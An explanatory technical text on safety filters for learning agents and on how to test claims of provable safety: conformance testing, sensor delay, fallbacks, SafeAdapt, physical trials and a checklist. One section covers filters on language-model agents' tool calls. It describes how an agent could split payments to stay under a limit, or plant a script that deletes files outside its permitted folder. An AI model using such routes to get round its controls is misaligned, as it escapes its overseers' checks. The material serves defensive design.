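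The agent's inputs should include whatever determines the border of the admissible set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The penalty for a typical correction might start at about a fifth of the reward for a good step, as on Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum. This is a rule of thumb, so the designer should also try weights ten times smaller and ten times larger, plus one run with no penalty. Hamilton and colleagues recommend at least five random seeds, because the result of a single run can be misleading.

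During training, the designer should log the task reward without the penalty, the intervention rate, the average correction size and the run length. Regular tests without exploration noise show what the policy itself has learned. In a simulator, the designer can repeat these tests with the filter off to measure how much the policy depends on it.

| What the logs show | Likely cause | First change to try |
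|---|---|---|
| PPO's interventions stay high and its task reward stays low | The tuples contain executed actions | Record the proposals |
| Many large corrections, but a good task reward | The penalty is too weak | Raise the weight |
| Many corrections, all small | The policy works close to the border | Reduce exploration noise before raising the weight |
| Interventions fall to almost none and the task reward falls too | The agent avoids the filter instead of doing the task | Lower the weight |
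| Runs become shorter while the penalised return rises | Ending a run costs less than continuing | Lower the weight or add a constant reward per step |
| Corrections persist at every weight | The agent cannot observe the border | Add constraint information to its inputs |
| Good results with the filter and poor ones without it | The policy depends on the filter | Keep the filter on, or raise the weight if a backup is needed |

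## Checking what has been guaranteed

Krasowski and colleagues' proof of a hard guarantee requires a conformant model, a safe starting state, and an admissible action in every state the system can reach. A filter on a real machine must also measure the state, finish its calculation in time, and allow for rounding errors. Anyone assessing a claim that a filtered agent is safe can ask for evidence on each of these points.

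### Whether the rule matches its purpose

A proof covers only the rule as it is formally written. Krasowski notes that people understand "never collide" intuitively, but formalising it is tedious, partly because safe driving also means following many traffic rules.

A filter proven to keep a robot arm below a speed limit could still let the arm cut someone. ISO 10218-2, a standard for collaborative robots, defines a reduced-speed mode in which any contact is considered safe while the robot moves at less than 0.25 m/s. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) argue that heavy robots exceed the permitted contact forces at this speed and that sharp tools can still injure. In one of their tests, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact. At 0.25 m/s, its energy would be ½ × 4.26 × 0.25²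 = 0.13 joules, which is above their limit of 0.02 joules for a sharp edge that traps a hand.

People who did not write a rule can test it by labeling recorded situations, including past accidents, as acceptable or unacceptable. If the formula accepts a recording they labeled unacceptable, the rule needs correcting before anyone looks at the proof.

### When the brakes are weaker than the model

If the car coasts at 8 m/s from 12 m to 8 m from the wall, the filter must then brake fully, and the car stops in time only if it decelerates by at least 4 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3.5 m/s², the car hits the wall about 1.5 seconds later at 2.8 m/s.

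A model monitor, which compares each new measurement with the model's prediction, would detect the problem too late. After half a second, the model predicts a speed of 6 m/s with 4.5 m left, but the car is travelling at 6.25 m/s with 4.44 m left. Stopping within 4.44 m would require braking at 4.4 m/s². A monitor that tolerates errors of 0.3 m/s in speed and 0.1 m in distance would never raise an alarm, because the speed differs from the prediction by only 0.25 m/s in each step.

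At 12 m, the car could still have stopped on the wet road. If the model had included a safety margin by assuming braking of 3.5 m/s², the filter would have accepted only accelerations up to −0.93 m/s² at that point, and the car would have stopped in time. On a dry road, the same margin makes the car brake earlier than necessary.

### Conformance testing

Engineers can base such margins on measurements. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* describes a conformance test for physical machines, which *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) uses to fit the model as well:

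1. Run a series of test cases and record the starting state, the inputs and the measured outputs.
2. For each case, compute the set of outputs that the model allows at each moment.
3. Check that every measurement lies inside its set. If one lies outside, the model fails.
4. Among the models that pass, choose the one with the smallest sets, since larger sets make the filter more cautious.

According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), safety properties carry over from the model to the real system if and only if the model's sets contain everything the real system can do in every possible test case. Engineers, however, can check only the cases they have measured. Verification must also use the same calculation as the conformance test, or a more cautious one. A team that passes the test with wide sets and later switches to a tighter calculation can no longer rely on the result.

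Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculate how much a finite number of tests can establish. If engineers fit k uncertainty parameters to n test cases, the probability that a new case lies entirely inside the predicted sets is, on average, at least

1 − k/(n + 1)

For example, suppose the only parameter is the weakest braking measured in 99 stops. If the next stop happens under the same mix of conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1 per cent chance of being the weakest. With six parameters, the formula requires 119 test cases for 95 per cent coverage, 599 for 99 per cent, and 5,999 for 99.9 per cent.

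A hard guarantee can therefore depend on a statistical one. With 99 per cent coverage, an average of up to ten in every 1,000 new runs may leave the predicted sets. Most of these runs need not end in an accident, but the proof does not cover them. The formula also holds only if future runs statistically resemble the tests, so 99 stops on a dry road provide no assurance for a wet road.

Lützow and colleagues tried the method on a car brake on a test bench, recording eight braking runs with the disc cold, hot, wet or corroded. They fitted six uncertainty parameters to six of the runs, and the resulting sets also enclosed the two they had held back. But with six parameters and six runs, the method guarantees an average coverage of only 14 per cent, and they say a useful guarantee would need far more tests and more varied braking commands.

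They then doubled one of the controller settings in the brake's software. The pressure built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the next run it left the predicted set. A change that makes a machine respond faster can therefore invalidate its model. They enlarged the sets to cover the new run. If no new measurements exist yet, they recommend adding a margin based on engineering judgement, which gives no statistical guarantee until new tests confirm it.

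Engineers can sometimes test a large machine in parts instead of as a whole. Lützow and colleagues prove that conformant models of separate parts, such as the hydraulics and the brake disc, form a conformant model when connected. The combined model is usually more conservative than one fitted to the whole machine.

### From the sensor to the executed action

The filter works with the measured state, which may differ from the true one. If the sensor shows 8 m when the wall is 7.5 m away, full braking from 8 m/s ends in a collision at 2 m/s. Thumm and colleagues assume that the system tracking people around their robot arm has known bounds on its error and delay, and that no body part moves faster than 1.6 m/s. Each tenth of a second of delay extends the region where a hand might be by 16 cm in every direction. Testers can compare the sensor with a more accurate instrument under the worst lighting,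 dirt and clutter expected. One reading outside the stated bound, or one missed person, shows that the assumption about the sensor is false.

Computing time matters because the machine keeps moving while the filter calculates. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall, coasting at 8 m/s, and each check takes a quarter of a second. A filter that ignores this delay accepts coasting, although the car is only 10 m from the wall when the action begins. Half a second later the car is 6 m away, and even with full braking it hits the wall at 4 m/s. Kochdumper and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to reserve a fixed time for the calculation, predict where the system could be when that time is up, and start the safety check from there. For the car, this lowers the highest admissible acceleration from 0 to −1.88 m/s². If the calculation overruns, the machine continues with its previous safe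 plan or carries out an emergency manoeuvre. The relevant figure is the longest computing time on the machine's own processor under full load, because an average can hide rare but long delays, as it did for projection in the energy simulation by Ceusters and colleagues.

The induction also requires a safe starting state. If a car is moving at 8 m/s and is 7 m from a wall when its filter switches on, it has no admissible action, and no filter can prevent the crash. The machine should therefore not give the agent control until the safety function accepts at least one action. It should repeat this check after every restart and whenever a person hands back control.

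A fallback must then exist at every later step. The basic filter of Kochdumper and colleagues proves safety only as far ahead as it predicts, which was 2 seconds for their model car and 0.8 seconds in their traffic scenarios. To extend the guarantee indefinitely, they suggest adding an emergency planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe final state. An inspector can check where the stored plans end, then make the solver fail and see what the machine does. Stopping is not always a safe final state, because a drone cannot simply switch off its motors and a stationary car on a motorway is in danger.

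Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can make a computer accept a false inequality. Standard floating-point arithmetic evaluates 0.1 + 0.7 < 0.8 as true, although the two sides are equal. Optimisation solvers cause larger errors, because they usually accept a solution that breaks a constraint by less than a set tolerance. The engineer can tighten every constraint by more than this tolerance, or use interval arithmetic, which rounds outwards so that the result always encloses the true value. Simplified equations also add errors. Hadjiloizou and colleagues used a drone model that holds only for small tilt angles, and at 20 degrees it overstates the sideways thrust by about 2 per cent. They warn that such errors can invalidate the guarantee, and adjusted the drone's limits to allow for them. Engineers can test for these problems by recomputing recorded decisions at higher precision with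 the full equations and looking for accepted actions that fail the second check.

### Safe because nothing happens

A machine that never moves can satisfy most safety rules. Thumm and colleagues compared several filters by how much of its planned path a robot arm could complete near a person. They recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in 30 three-minute trials, and then simulated the arm's response. One filter stopped the arm whenever any part of the body came within 1.17 m of its base. This was provably safe under their assumptions, but the arm completed only 6.8 per cent of its path. With a filter that stopped it at the last possible moment before contact, the arm completed 59.2 per cent.

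Their own filter allows contact if the arm moves slowly enough not to injure. It predicts whether the arm could trap a body part against a table or between two of its own links, and if so, applies a much lower limit on the arm's kinetic energy. For a sharp edge touching a hand, the limit is 0.02 joules with trapping and 0.375 joules without, or about 0.10 and 0.42 m/s at an effective mass of 4.26 kg. The arm completed 92.6 per cent of its path with this filter. The safety proof depends on the same assumptions as those for the other two filters.

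Some tasks, such as handing over objects, are impossible under a rule that forbids contact. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for robots that work with people, includes handovers. In addition to a filter that stops the robot before any contact, it therefore offers a mode that slows the robot to 5 mm/s before contact.

An agent can also have a low violation rate while making little progress. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested each filter in 1,000 simulated car races. With a filter designed only to avoid collisions, the car was safe in 98.2 per cent of races but got stuck behind slower opponents and overtook only once per race. With a filter also designed to get ahead and stay ahead, the car was safe in 98.0 per cent of races, overtook 9.6 times per race, and finished two laps in 97 seconds instead of 111. A safety claim therefore needs a measure of progress as well as the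 violation rate.

### Safe in the sense of not being at fault

A guarantee of legal or passive safety does not cover unavoidable accidents that others cause, because these do not count as violations. Thumm and colleagues assume that a person does not actively move into painful contact with the robot arm. If somebody stumbles against it, the contact energy could exceed the limit without contradicting the proof.

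Anyone accepting the claim should therefore ask for a list of the accidents that do not count as violations and an estimate of how often they happen. If other drivers break the assumed traffic rules once in 1,000 trips, passengers face that risk no matter how well the filter works. A log of such events can also be used to check whether the assumption is realistic.

### Removing the filter after training

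The proof covers the agent and the filter together, so the hard guarantee no longer holds if engineers remove the filter, even if the agent keeps most of its skill.

Training a policy to be safe does not replace filtering its actions. Kochdumper and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region, with a penalty for every violation. Training took 2 million steps to converge, compared with 400,000 for an agent trained with a filter, and the quadrotor still entered the forbidden region afterwards. In *CarryOn* (2026), a large robot policy trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still broke the safety rule in 52.6 per cent of test episodes with obstacles and human hands. A geometric filter reduced violations in these tests but did not eliminate them. Even with the filter, another robot policy broke the rule in 17.2 per cent of episodes.

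A filter can also hide the fact that a policy has become less safe during further training, because the filter corrects it more often and the violation count stays at zero. A rising intervention rate may be the only visible sign. In a simulated drone test by Kochdumper and colleagues, the filter changed the agent's action in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88 per cent. When the filter intervenes this often, the absence of violations is little evidence that the policy itself is safe.

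### Certifying the policy's updates instead

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, prove a property of the policy itself, so it needs no filter at run time. They start with a policy that is safe in one task and want to train it for a second without losing its safety in the first. The method, SafeAdapt, has three stages:

1. List every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, together with the safe actions there.
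2. Find a range around each of the network's parameters such that every network within these ranges prefers a safe action in all the listed states.
3. Train on the new task with an ordinary algorithm. After each update, move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end.

The second stage calculates bounds on the network's outputs over ranges of parameters. If a state has M safe actions, their probabilities must add up to more than M/(M + 1). The most likely safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. The test is conservative, since a policy can fail it and still give a safe action the highest probability.

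The theorem guarantees that no update makes the policy prefer an unsafe action in the first task. It assumes that the states and actions are finite in number, that every listed state has a safe action, that the original policy passes the test, and that the agent always takes its most likely action. The second assumption is hard to meet for machines with momentum. A car travelling too fast towards a wall eventually reaches a state where every action leads to a crash, so a list based on looking one step ahead is not enough. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the list from a filter that looks further ahead.

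In the tests, an agent had to cross a frozen lake with holes, which were in different places in the second task. The table gives averages over ten training runs on a four-by-four grid. The middle method discourages changes to important parameters but does not forbid them.

| Training on the second task | Listed states with a safe choice, first task | Safe runs, first task | Success, second task |
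|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing parameters | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show that an average over states can be very misleading, because nine runs in ten were unsafe even though 88 per cent of the listed states were handled safely. On larger lakes, up to eight by eight cells, SafeAdapt stayed safe in the first task but did slightly worse in the second.

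SafeAdapt and a filter guarantee different things:

| | Filter | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | Every executed action | The policy's preferred action in the first task |
| A new task | Covered if the model still holds | Not covered |
| Later training | Unrestricted | Parameters must stay within their ranges |
| Work while the machine runs | A check at every step | None |
| Present scale | Cars, drones and robot arms | Small grids |

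The second row matters most in practice. SafeAdapt does not prove that the agent avoids the holes in the new task. The method suits an agent that must return to its old task, and a filter could protect that agent in the new one.

### What physical trials add

A simulation may share the model's mistakes, while a physical trial can expose them. Most published trials are small.

| Machine | Trials | Result with the filter | Guarantee |
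|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, Thumm and colleagues | 100 trapping contacts with a measuring device | No force above its limit | Hard, under the stated assumptions |
| Model race car, Kochdumper and colleagues | Drives past an obstacle | Reached the goal, but crashed without the filter | Hard, for each 2-second plan |
| Drone on a figure of eight, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | 5 flights per agent | Higher return and smoother flight | Constraints softened |
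| Drone in a canyon, Hadjiloizou and colleagues | 5 flights per version | 25 or 63 per cent of actions accepted | Fallback not proved safe |

The robot arm has the most thorough tests. Thumm and colleagues pressed four tool shapes against a device that imitates five parts of the body, five times each. They also let the arm strike a pendulum to test contacts without trapping, and the energy stayed below the limit. But the arm followed a programmed path rather than a learned policy, and in the trapping tests the researchers entered the person's position by hand. The measurements therefore support the energy calculation but not the tracking of people. In a separate trial, the real arm completed 93.7 per cent of its path with a person working beside it. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) tested the learning version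 of this filter in a simulator, using recorded human movements.

Kochdumper and colleagues derived the race car's bounds on disturbances and measurement errors from recorded drives, so their trial included a conformance test. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), another small car drove ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, averaging 1.07 m/s. Its filter was a trained network, so the evidence that the car is safe comes from the trials.

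Ten laps or five flights without an accident cannot establish a low accident rate. If runs are independent, a car with a 26 per cent chance of a collision per lap would still complete ten clean laps about once in 20 attempts. Five clean flights would be about as likely with a 45 per cent chance of an accident per flight. Ruling out a risk above 0.1 per cent per run with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 runs without an accident. A proof can replace most of these runs, but only if separate tests support its assumptions.

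### Rules for the tool calls of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to send an email, change a file or make a payment. A filter can check each call against a formal rule before it takes effect, just as it checks an acceleration. If the check is correct and the agent cannot bypass it, every executed call obeys the rule.

That proof does not cover the consequences of the call. Suppose a rule limits each payment to 100 euros. Twenty payments of 99 euros would all pass, although they total 1,980 euros. An automaton that keeps a running total can prevent this, because the total depends only on the calls. Other consequences depend on the outside world. For example, a rule may allow the agent to write only to a project folder, but the agent may save a script there that deletes files elsewhere when another program runs it.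 To rule this out, the engineer would also need a conformant model of the other program.

The strongest claims are possible when the tool itself limits what a call can do, as with a database account that can read but not write. The fallback also needs checking, even if it only refuses the call. Refusing is usually harmless, but refusing the second half of a transfer could leave the money in neither account.

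### A checklist for accepting a safety claim

| Point to check | Evidence to ask for | Reason to reject or narrow the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Independent people's verdicts on recorded cases | The formula accepts a case that they reject |
| Model | Conformance tests in all intended conditions, repeated after every change | A measurement outside the predicted set |
| Measured state | Comparison with a more accurate instrument | An error above the bound, or a missed object |
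| Computing time | Longest time on the real processor under full load | An overrun without a safe plan in reserve |
| Start | A check before every handover to the agent | No admissible action at the first step |
| Fallback | Plans that end in a lasting safe state, and forced solver failures | "No solution" in the log, or an untested fallback |
| Numerical error | Decisions recomputed at higher precision | An accepted action that fails the second check |
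| Meaning of "safe" | A list of accidents that do not count | Excluded accidents are common |
| Usefulness | Task completion beside the violation rate | The machine is safe mainly because it stands still |
| Filter in use | Proof that every action passes through it, and the intervention rate over time | A bypass, a removed filter or a rising rate |
| Physical trials | Number of runs, conditions and interventions | Few runs, or key inputs entered by hand |
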